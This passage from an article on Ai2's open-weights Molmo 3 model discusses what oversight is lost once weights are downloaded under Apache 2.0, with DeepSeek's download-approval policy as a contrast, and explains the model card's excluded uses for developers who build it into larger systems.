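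On the Playground, Ai2 can see how people use the model and block anyone who abuses it. It can't do either with downloaded copies, and users don't have to accept any terms before downloading. Ai2 also can't recall a model if a serious problem turns up, because Apache 2.0 lets people keep and share their copies. On the day Molmo 3 was released, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published a policy that keeps its commitment to open weights but requires a separate approval before anyone can download a model, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

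Molmo 3 poses less risk than a strong general model because its abilities are narrow. The card excludes coding, using tools, operating a computer and controlling a robot directly.

These exclusions mostly describe tasks Ai2 didn't build the model for, and Apache 2.0 allows developers to train it for any of them. For a web agent, MolmoWeb 2 is a better starting point because Ai2 trained it for that purpose. The exclusions matter most to developers who put Molmo 3 inside a larger system. If another model plans the work and uses Molmo 3 to locate a cup, for example, Molmo 3 stays within its intended use, but the developer still has to decide what the system does when the location is wrong.
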